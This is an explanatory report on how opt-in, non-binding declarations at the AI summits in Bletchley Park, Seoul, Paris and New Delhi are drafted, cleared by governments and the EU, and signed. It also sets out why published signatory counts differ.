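# Opt-in declarations at AI summits: how they are negotiated, who signs and who declines

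## What an opt-in summit declaration is

An opt-in declaration is a written statement that governments issue at an international meeting and that applies only to those that choose to be named in it. It creates no legal duty. A government that dislikes the text can leave its name off, and the others can still publish it. The main texts of the international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) have been opt-in declarations since November 2023.

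Four of these summits have taken place, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026. They bring heads of government and ministers together with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and they mainly discussed "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Paris agenda included investment, culture and the environment.

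No treaty set up the AI summit series. It has no fixed membership or voting rule, and even the choice of host is informal. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it would like to hold one. It then found the money, from its existing budget and outside contributors, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss president confirmed Geneva as the next venue at that summit, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028. The Geneva summit is now set for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Because an AI summit has no charter, it cannot take decisions on behalf of the governments that attend, and each government can commit only itself.

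The first declaration in the series was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because its developers lose control of it. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base national policies on it, while accepting that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They also committed to supporting an international research network on frontier safety and to meeting again in 2024. The United States and China both joined, as did every other government at the summit, Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

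### One meeting, five possible outcomes

The opt-in form is easiest to understand when compared with the alternatives. Suppose 30 states at a summit are considering a draft on testing advanced AI models. Twenty-eight are content with it, but two object to one paragraph and will not drop their objection.

If the draft is a treaty, the 28 can sign it, but each state must usually then complete its own domestic procedure and formally consent to be bound. For the United States, an international agreement enters into force only once the country has met the requirements of domestic and international law and the president has ratified it or otherwise given formal consent (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind anyone. So the 28 may get binding law among themselves, perhaps some years later, and the two objectors will owe nothing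 under it. A treaty is therefore opt-in too, but unlike a declaration, it is legally binding on the states that join. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the UK and other governments there welcomed the work.

Participants issue a consensus text only if none of them objects. The G7 and the G20, the two main clubs of large economies, usually work this way. Here the two objectors hold a veto, so either the negotiators soften the paragraph until both accept it, or there is no text. If a text does appear, it has the authority of all 30 states, but an outsider cannot tell from it which of them wanted stronger wording.

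The host can avoid the problem by writing a chair's summary, which is its own account of the meeting. This gives the host a lot of freedom, but no other government is answerable for what the summary says. In the invented case, the host could describe the disputed paragraph and report that most participants favoured it, without naming anyone. The UK issued a summary at Bletchley alongside the declaration, "in their capacity as Chair", and included several ideas that are not in the declaration. One, attributed to "multiple participants", was that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal footing. Another, attributed to no one, was that developers might in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it.

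If the United Nations General Assembly voted 28 to two for a resolution, it would be an act of the whole Assembly, including the two members that voted against it, and the record would list them. The resolution would normally be only a recommendation, so the vote alone would not make it more binding than a summit declaration. The Assembly can also adopt a resolution without a vote, as it did in early 2024 with one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

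The last possibility is the opt-in declaration. The disputed paragraph stays in, and the text appears with 28 names under it. The two objectors have neither blocked the text nor been outvoted, but anyone who compares the list of names with the list of attendees can see that they did not join. "Non-signature" is a convenient word for this. It applies only to governments that attended and could have joined, since those the host never invited have not declined anything.

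Objectors do not lose all their influence when they lose the veto. If two of 30 states object and both are small with no AI industry, the other 28 may go ahead without them. If the two are home to the leading developers, the host may well prefer a weaker paragraph with 30 signatories to a strong one with 28, and will bargain accordingly. The majority has a better fallback than under consensus because it can still issue the declaration if bargaining fails, but how much better depends on who the objectors are.

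Every government present at Bletchley joined the declaration, so it looked the same as a consensus text. The opt-in format became visible only at later summits, when China did not join the Seoul texts and the United States and the United Kingdom did not join the Paris one.

The summits have also used different terms for those who join. The names are listed as "countries represented" at Bletchley, "signatory countries" in Paris and "endorsing" countries and organisations in New Delhi. The practical effect is the same, so in this report "signatory" means any country or international organisation on these lists.

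### What "non-binding" means

States can make written promises to one another without making law. The European Union calls these texts non-binding instruments. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on how they operate. The conclusions are provisional, but they are the most recent careful statement on the subject. Rolf Einar Fife presented them as chair of the drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026). Their definition covers written agreements among states, among international organisations, or between the two, where the agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" and has no other binding effect under international law.

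Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. The first thing to check is whether the text states this expressly. A clause declaring an agreement non-binding normally settles the question, but other provisions may contradict it, such as a procedure for settling disputes. Where there is no such clause, one has to weigh all the evidence, including the circumstances in which states adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The title does not decide the question. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, the International Court of Justice found that a document called a memorandum of understanding was a binding treaty.

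None of the main texts from the four AI summits has a sentence declaring the whole text non-binding. The New Delhi signatories came closest, but they applied the words "voluntary and non-binding" to particular initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources, and to guidelines and principles in general (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Under the committee's scheme, the texts' status therefore has to be judged from their wording and setting, which show that they are almost certainly non-binding. The governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and they made no provision for ratification, entry into force or disputes.

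These texts are non-binding because the states that sign them intend only a political commitment, not because the wording is vague. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, pointed out that even a loose duty to consult or to negotiate is a legal obligation, and that a third party may judge, within limits, whether a state has carried it out in good faith. Commitments that states intend to be binding "solely at the political level" belong to a separate class. A summit pledge could therefore name a figure and a deadline and still create no legal duty. The ministers in Seoul came some way towards such a pledge when they planned to work out, before the Paris summit, the thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would be severe unless mitigated.

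American rules make the same distinction. Under the federal regulation on international agreements in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a document that the parties intend to have "political or moral weight" but no legal force is not an international agreement. The regulation's example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states from both sides of the Cold War accepted common principles on security and human rights. The parties' intentions are not always clear. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* notes that observers disagreed about the legal force of the Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War, and suggests that the governments may have used "calculated ambiguity".

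A government can join or leave an opt-in declaration easily. It does not have to ratify anything, no court will enforce the text, and a later government can drop the commitment without breaking the law. Governments value this flexibility. In *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a submission to the Commission, the US government named it as a principal benefit because it lets states record shared understandings and make political commitments with very little procedure.

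A signature can matter even though the declaration is not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* says that non-binding texts "may still carry significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Those incentives could come from legislators, journalists and other governments, who can remind a government of what it signed, and from its own officials, who can cite the signature when they ask for money or staff to do the work. A declaration also gives the next negotiation a starting point. At Bletchley the participants agreed to support an independent report on the science of AI safety, and six months later in Seoul the ministers took note of the interim version and said they looked forward to the final one.

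A non-binding declaration can also have legal side effects, and the Commission's definition includes the words "as such" to allow for them. Some members of the drafting committee observed that a non-binding text can count as evidence of how states interpret an existing treaty, and the committee accepted that such a text may have binding effects within a state's own legal system. These effects probably matter less for AI declarations than the politics does, because there is so little treaty law on AI for a declaration to help interpret.

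A declaration's political weight is real but uneven, because it depends on whether the text contains something that can be checked and whether somebody checks it. The Bletchley signatories qualified one of their promises to collaborate with "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that anyone has broken it. Perhaps the best evidence that signatures carry some weight is that governments sometimes refuse to give them, which they would have little reason to do if signing meant nothing. CSIS noted that the two governments that did not sign in Paris dominated the news.

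### Different groups, different texts

Because governments can choose whether to join a text, a host can offer them more than one. Diplomats use the term "variable geometry" when different groups of states accept different commitments within the same process. The phrase comes from debates about European integration, where it describes arrangements that only some member states have joined, such as the euro.

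Seoul is the clearest case among the AI summits. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the texts. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a short declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including all ten from the first group, joined the European Union in a longer statement that was more specific in places. A government could therefore join both texts, only the second, or neither.

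A subset statement is a separate text that only some of the governments at a summit sign. Its signatories usually agree to something more specific than the general declaration. In an early example at Bletchley, all the governments present agreed the declaration, and a day later some countries agreed with the leading AI companies on a plan for testing new models before release.

Such texts can usefully be compared by breadth, the number of governments that sign, and depth, how much the text calls for beyond what those governments would have done anyway. Depth takes judgement to assess, and the table below covers only breadth. Its figures come from the published texts, using the Prime Minister of Canada's copy (2025) for Paris and the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' copy for New Delhi.

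| Summit | Date | Main text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders | 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent on AI safety science | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, ministers | 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
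| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi | February 2026 (text dated 19 February) | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and in New Delhi. At least one of the three was missing from each of the Seoul and Paris declarations, although Paris had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley.

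## Drafting the text and clearing it with governments

A summit declaration on AI is usually nearly finished before the leaders arrive. The host government writes a first draft and sends it to the governments it hopes will sign. Officials in each government compare the draft with their own laws and policies and send back comments. The host decides which comments to accept, revises the text and recirculates it, sometimes several times. Once the host stops revising, each government decides whether to sign.

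An opt-in declaration differs most from a consensus text in the final stage of drafting. Diplomats normally put square brackets around wording they have not yet agreed. According to a Worldcrunch commentary on the Paris summit, diplomats and experts usually work on a text for weeks and leave only a few bracketed passages for the leaders to settle. A host that needs everyone's consent must resolve every bracket, but a host collecting signatures can settle the wording itself. The late drafts for Paris and New Delhi had no disputed passages in brackets. Their only gaps were for the number of participating countries and, in the New Delhi draft, the countries' names, where the drafters had typed "A", "B" and "C".

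### Envoys and sherpas

The host government appoints an envoy to prepare the summit and win support for its outcomes. A sherpa is the official who negotiates a summit text for a head of government. The G7 and the G20 have long used the term. The AI summits have no standing group of sherpas, so a new host must first find out who can speak for each government. That may be someone in the leader's office, the foreign ministry or the technology ministry.

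The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed two representatives for the Bletchley summit: Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a senior official who had been the UK's sherpa for the G7 and G20. Clifford shared the UK's objectives on 10 September 2023, seven weeks before the summit, according to *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. The first two, which became central to the declaration, were a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and the need for action, and a process for international collaboration. The others concerned measures for organisations to take, areas for joint work on safety, and examples of the good that safe AI could do. Governments therefore had a fair idea in advance of what the UK would ask them to sign.

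President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the Paris summit was Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. A week before it opened, she said that a few large players from a few countries were driving AI, and that France wanted "to promote more inclusive development" (Fortune, 2025). The word "inclusive" went into the statement's title. France had also invited India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to co-host, to help win other governments' support. Bouverot's opinions may have affected what the draft left out. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the draft before the summit, reported that she had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" and linked her view to how little of the draft covered them. The link is plausible because the host writes the first version, but France had also chosen a much wider agenda than Bletchley's, which would have left less room for safety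 under any envoy.

In the months before Paris, France and India also ran a working group on AI governance, co-chaired by Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry. The group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its task was to find points of consensus and draw a "cartography", or map, of the field, not to negotiate a declaration, though the map had some influence on one late draft.

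Singh's ministry organised the New Delhi summit a year later, and its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke publicly for the Indian negotiators. The officials who went through other governments' comments line by line do not appear in the published accounts, and neither do most of the people who handled the drafts for governments in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere.

### Winning China's signature at Bletchley

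The UK's hardest diplomatic task in 2023 was getting China to attend and sign. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the decision to invite China was politically difficult. The UK accepted that some of China's interests in AI were far from those of democratic countries, but it judged that a discussion of catastrophic harms needed to include China. It also believed it could act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. British officials then spent weeks persuading Beijing to attend and sign the text.

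Attending and signing were separate decisions for China, but each affected the other. A refusal to sign is public, so a government has good reason to find out what the text will contain before it accepts the invitation. If China had come to Bletchley and refused to sign, the first AI summit would have opened with a public split between the two leading AI powers. China and the UK therefore both had an interest in settling the wording early, and they seem to have done so. The attending countries agreed the declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit, according to the UK government (2023), and nearly 30 governments are unlikely to have negotiated it that morning.

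It is less clear what the UK conceded in return, because the British government has not published its drafts and public accounts do not say what changes China asked for. The final text allows national approaches to differ with national circumstances and leaves out the testing plan that a smaller group agreed with companies the next day, both of which would have made signing easier. But the wording on national circumstances would also have suited the United States, which had no general AI law, and the EU, which was about to pass one. Without a draft to compare, there is not enough evidence to call that wording a concession to Beijing.

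### How the European Union clears a text

Most governments clear a declaration through internal messages that outsiders don't see. The European Union's process is better documented because the European Commission, the EU's executive, can sign for the Union only with the approval of the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. The EU's institutions have had written arrangements for approving non-binding instruments since December 2017.

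The Commission first informs the Council that it intends to take part, and the Council authorises it to negotiate. Officials from the member states then discuss drafts in a working party and send written comments, which the Commission can take back to the host. Once the text is final, the Commission submits it to the Council, which decides whether the Commission may endorse it on behalf of the Union.

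Paris is the fullest example, and the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates. The Commission sent its note on 19 November 2024, and the Council authorised negotiations on 2 December. The working party on telecommunications discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. On 4 February the Commission submitted the final version, which it had revised to reflect the member states' comments.

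The last stage took less than two days. On 5 February, the member states' ambassadors in Brussels chose to hold the vote in writing. The same day, the Council's secretariat asked delegations to answer yes or no by noon on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The secretariat extended the deadline twice, and the vote closed at 19:09 that evening with every delegation in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

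Italy voted yes but attached a statement about a platform for public-interest AI, one of the summit's main projects. The draft announced that "founding members" had launched the platform, without naming them. Although preparation had taken two months, Italy said there were still "not enough details about it available to date" and reserved the right to decide later whether to join.

The procedure for Seoul took less than two weeks. The Commission first asked for approval on 8 May 2024, and member states discussed the drafts of the leaders' declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement the same day. The final versions followed on 13 May, and the Council was due to approve them on 21 May, the day the summit opened. In the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission said it was rushed because the organisers had told it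 only at a late stage that they wanted governments to sign anything. It therefore merged the two steps, so the request before ministers on 21 May was to let the Commission negotiate texts it had already submitted as final.

The Seoul papers also allowed the Commission to accept further changes needed to secure agreement by the time of the summit, provided they did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". This is a sensible clause for a text that other governments are still negotiating, because it lets the EU agree to small edits without consulting 27 governments again and limits what the Commission's negotiators can accept.

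EU member states received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration on 10 February 2026 (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Three days later they received the text for approval, in a note marked as the second step (Council of the European Union, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). The matter was on the ambassadors' agenda for 18 February, again with a proposal to vote in writing, according to an entry in the Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents (*Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026).

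| Stage | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission informs the Council | 8 May | 19 November 2024 | Earlier first step |
| Council authorises negotiation | Merged with final approval | 2 December 2024 | Earlier first step |
| Member states receive or discuss drafts | 8 May | 14, 21 and 31 January | 10 February (revised draft) |
| Final text reaches the Council | 13 May | 4 February | 13 February |
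| Approval | Due 21 May | 6 February | Written vote, on the agenda for 18 February |
| Summit | 21–22 May | 10–11 February | Text dated 19 February |

### From draft to final text

Changes to the text in its last days can be traced for two of the four summits. The UK has not published drafts of the Bletchley Declaration. For Seoul, the EU's covering note shows that the three texts changed between 8 and 13 May in response to member states' comments, but not how they changed or whether anyone later used the permission to make small adjustments.

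Three versions of the Paris statement are available, and their main paragraphs differ only in one sentence and the number of countries attending. The first is a leaked draft dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer published. The second, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is the text the EU approved, which the secretariat circulated on 7 February with a minor correction to the title. The third, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is the version the French presidency issued on 11 February.

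The sentence on international discussions of AI governance is weaker in the published version than in the text the EU approved. The approved text described joint work by the signatories: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the published version, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums where governments examine the subject. Oddly, the weaker wording is the older one, since it already appeared in the leaked draft of 30 January.

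This could have happened in at least two ways. France may have adopted the mapping sentence after 30 January, perhaps because of comments at the working party the next day, and then returned to the earlier wording when another government objected. Or two versions may have been in circulation, with the EU approving one while France continued to work on the other. The mapping sentence almost certainly refers to the "cartography" that Singh and Verdier's working group set out to draw. The co-chairs released their statement about that work under their own names. This would make sense if some governments did not want to be answerable for the map, but it does not show that any objected.

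France also added footnotes. One named the nine founding members of the public-interest platform: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. This partly answered Italy's question; Italy was not a founding member. Another tied the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process of the early 2000s that gave companies and civil society a role in discussing internet policy but treated policy authority as a right of states. A government seems to have requested this footnote because it did not want companies and campaign groups to have equal standing with states, though nobody has reported which government. A third footnote, already in the version the EU approved, limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada omits these footnotes, so its readers would not learn that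 the statement excludes military AI.

The New Delhi text changed even less. The version that EU member states received on 10 February is the same in substance as the one India's Ministry of External Affairs published. The Indian drafters corrected "In complimentarily with" to "In complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", two errors that were still in the text sent to the EU's ambassadors for approval. They also changed "centered" to "centred" in one place, added a comma, removed the blank for the number of countries and widened the heading of the list to include international organisations.

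Any real bargaining over the New Delhi text therefore took place before 10 February. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that India's proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The draft of 10 February already has the new name. The consultancy also notes that "inclusivity", a theme of Modi's speech at the summit, is missing from the declaration, and it suggests that outside pressure softened parts of the text. The word is missing from the 10 February draft too, so if India did remove it under pressure, it did so before then. The consultancy does not name the governments that asked for either change. The United States is an obvious guess, because it complained about similar language in Paris.

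### Can a late objector still change the text?

Once dozens of governments have cleared a text, a government that objects in the last few days seems to have to choose between signing and staying out. All 27 EU member states signed the Paris statement in their own names, making up nearly half of the 58 countries on the list, and they had voted on a particular wording. A substantive change would have required them to consult their capitals again with four days left. Other signatories would also have had to check the new version, and some might have asked for changes in return.

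The Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025, six days after EU officials had begun to discuss a draft of the Paris statement. On the first day of the summit, the Times reported that the US had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations (cited in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh). *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the same three subjects as American objections. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks gave a slightly different account, saying that language about multilateralism had put the US off, according to a Financial Times report reproduced by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

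The drafts allow a partial check on these reports. The draft of 30 January does not mention existential risk, so that subject cannot have kept the US from signing the final text. Either France had already agreed to a US demand to leave it out, or France had never planned to include it. The January draft's references to the environment and the UN stayed in the final text, as did the priority on "reinforcing international cooperation", which the Financial Times quoted as an example of multilateral language. If the US asked France to remove these passages in the last ten days, France refused.

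The British case is less clear. On the final day Downing Street declined to comment on "live" discussions in Paris and said it had "worked with the French throughout this process", according to Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders declaration at AI summit* (2025). The prime minister's spokesperson also described the talks as ongoing in Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. PYMNTS reported that a British government source cited specific language the UK had been unable to amend, but the source did not identify it. It is also unclear when the UK first raised the matter. If British officials had been working with the French throughout, they may have objected in January and lost. A government can take part from the start and still have to choose between accepting the host's wording and staying out.

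These cases broadly support the idea of a yes-or-no choice, but governments had a little more room than that. The mapping sentence in the Paris statement differed from the one the EU had approved only days earlier, even though the papers for that vote, unlike those for Seoul, had no clause allowing later adjustments. Someone on the French side could therefore still change the text. A government can also sign and record a reservation, as Italy did inside the EU's procedure. The EU itself seems to have done something similar in New Delhi, endorsing the declaration but withholding support from projects it thought duplicated the UN's work, according to DGA Group. The wording made this easier because signatories mostly "take note of" the projects, which in diplomatic usage does not imply approval.

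No government is known to have obtained a substantive change to the text in the final week before the Paris or New Delhi summit. Such a change may have been possible, since a host may still bargain for a signature it values. But France would have had to weigh an American signature against the governments that wanted the UN and the environment in the text, and the US may not have offered to sign even if France had given way.

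### Choosing when to circulate the draft, and to whom

A host that starts early gives every government time to consult its ministries and lawyers, but the political situation can change in the meantime. The working group for Paris began its seven months of meetings before the American election of November 2024, and a new administration was in office by the time the United States had to decide on the statement. Long consultation also gives each participant time to ask for a mention of its own projects. The Paris statement acknowledges work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20 in a single sentence, which reads like the result of many such requests.

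Starting late leaves less time for these additions and for leaks, but it puts pressure on governments with slow procedures. The EU cleared the Seoul texts by merging its two steps, which it could do partly because its member states did not object. A government that cannot finish in time has to stay off the list, at least at first, and outsiders may mistake its absence for a refusal. A government may also sign a text it has not properly examined. That does little harm if the text is general, but it is a poor basis for a promise that officials are supposed to carry out.

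Hosts also have to decide who sees the draft. The EU's working papers for Paris and New Delhi were marked "LIMITE", which restricts them to the EU institutions and national governments. Closed circulation lets officials suggest compromises without defending them in public, but it also prevents outside experts from pointing out what is missing. When the Paris draft leaked, experts quickly noticed that it did not follow up the Seoul ministers' plan to propose severe-risk thresholds before the summit. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. By then the summit was only days away, and none of the criticism changed the text.

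France had consulted outsiders about the summit's subjects, which is easier than consulting them about wording. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, told Transformer that the planned observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations from a consultation before the summit. Publishing a full draft would have brought similar comments on the wording while France could still change it. But governments might also have taken public positions early and then found it embarrassing to change them. Comments like Bradley's can prompt this. He also said that the US would have no interest in signing a text like the leaked one, and that if it declined, the UK should strongly consider declining too.

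A host that keeps its draft closed may still face criticism if the text leaks, but too late to use it to improve the draft. According to RUSI's commentary, the leaked Paris statement was "the talk of the town" on the summit's first morning, and delegates were discussing its weaknesses before the host had presented it.

India kept its text closed for longer, and journalists learned about it from Brussels. On 20 February 2026, the day after the date on the declaration, Vaishnaw declined to give details of what was in it, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He said there was "huge consensus" on the text and that India was holding it back for another day to add more names. The wording had barely changed in ten days. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) had meanwhile announced that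 the EU "will endorse" the text and quoted a line from the preamble. TIME could report little more about the declaration than that line. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) went further because MLex had obtained the draft that the EU was considering.

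## Opening the text for signature and counting the names

Governments seldom physically sign a summit declaration or hold a signing ceremony, although ministers and journalists usually say that they "sign" it. A government tells the host that it supports the text, and the host adds the government's name. The published declarations from the four AI summits carry no signatures and name only countries and organisations. The Australian government uses both "signed" and "agreed" for the Seoul texts, while the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) uses only "agreed".

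A summit declaration has only the list of signatories that the host publishes, which the host can change at any time. It has no depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original of a treaty and records who joined and when.

### Where the names go

The Seoul drafters put the names in the opening sentence. The leaders' declaration begins "We, world leaders representing Australia, Canada, the European Union" and then lists the rest of the 11. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens the same way, naming 27 countries and the EU. This makes clear whose commitments follow, but it makes adding a government later awkward. The host would have to rewrite the sentence, which would then be untrue if that government had not been at the session.

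The other three hosts put the names at the end, where they can add one without changing the text. A note under the Bletchley list defines "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, which covers the EU. France and India numbered their lists.

A dated note on the Bletchley page also records that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. New Zealand was not represented at the 2023 summit, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), so it had not declined to sign. It had already joined the ministers' statement in Seoul when its science minister, Judith Collins, announced the decision (Collins, in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*), so the late signature probably added little to what it had promised. The note lets readers see both the original list and the addition. The Paris and New Delhi lists do not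 show when each government joined.

### The Paris count: 58, 60 or 61

The Élysée, the French president's office, issued two different lists on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. The English release had 73 lines but only 72 different names, because Estonia appeared twice. Of these names, 57 were states. The other 15 included the UN, the OECD, the European Commission and the African Union Commission, as well as the AI company Hugging Face, the consumer organisation BEUC and the French university Sciences Po.

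The French release, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has 60 names: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same list. The 73-line list is probably older, since it has the obvious mistake of naming Estonia twice. The shorter list corrects this, adds Cambodia and omits the companies and campaign groups. France may have removed them because it had negotiated the text with governments and wanted only governments and their organisations to answer for it. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) still reproduces the longer list, so anyone who relies on that page will count Hugging Face as a signatory and miss Cambodia.

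Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that, according to the Élysée, more countries could still sign in the hours after the event. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* referred to "60 signatories so far". The next morning Aletihad published *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025). On 13 February Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 63 signatories: 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

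The rise from 58 states to 61 fits the Élysée's remark about late signatures, but Climate Action does not name the newcomers.

The figures of 58, 60 and 61 can therefore all be right, depending on the date and on whether the two organisations are included, but several other published counts are wrong. CSIS gave the total as "61 countries and regional blocs", although 61 covers only the states. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives the number of signatories as both 60 and 64, and 64 matches none of these lists. Aletihad took 61 to be the number of countries that attended. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* made the opposite mistake and attributed the statement to "around a hundred countries". This mistake is easy to make because the Paris text begins with the words "Participants from over 100 countries"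 and lists the signatories only at the end.

### The New Delhi count: from "more than 70" to 92

France published its declaration and then kept collecting signatures, whereas India collected signatures before publishing. On Friday 20 February 2026, when journalists were expecting the declaration, Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, said that it had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are just trying to maximize the number." Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) quotes him comparing his total with the "about 60" of the previous summit and adding that many ministers were still in discussions. He did not say which countries had or had not signed.

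India still had not published the text on Saturday afternoon. At 9.15 that evening, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. If the extra day was meant to add signatories, it seems to have worked, though some of the additions may have been governments that already planned to sign but had not finished their own procedures.

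Vaishnaw divided the 88 into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas. The list does not show which state is the additional one, which either joined after 24 February or was left out of the earlier counts.

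| List | States | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 11 February 2025, English release | 57 | 15, including companies and campaign groups | 72 (on 73 lines) |
| Paris, 11 February 2025, French release and Canadian copy | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Paris, by 13 February 2025 | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| New Delhi, 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| New Delhi, 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| New Delhi, foreign ministry's list, undated | 90 | 2 | 92 |

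Most of the other New Delhi figures come from omitting or mislabelling the two organisations, the EU and IFAD. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which has the correct number of states at the time but omits IFAD. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts both organisations as nations in its headline.

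A report by EnterpriseAM makes a subtler error, stating that 89 nations and two organisations signed on Saturday. This combines the total from 24 February with the date of 21 February. The error probably arose because the Indian government later edited its original press release to include the three new countries, as World Trade Scanner's *Signatories Rise to 91 as More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted. EnterpriseAM cites the government's press office, and the edited release lists 91 names under a date when there were 88.

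### What the number leaves out

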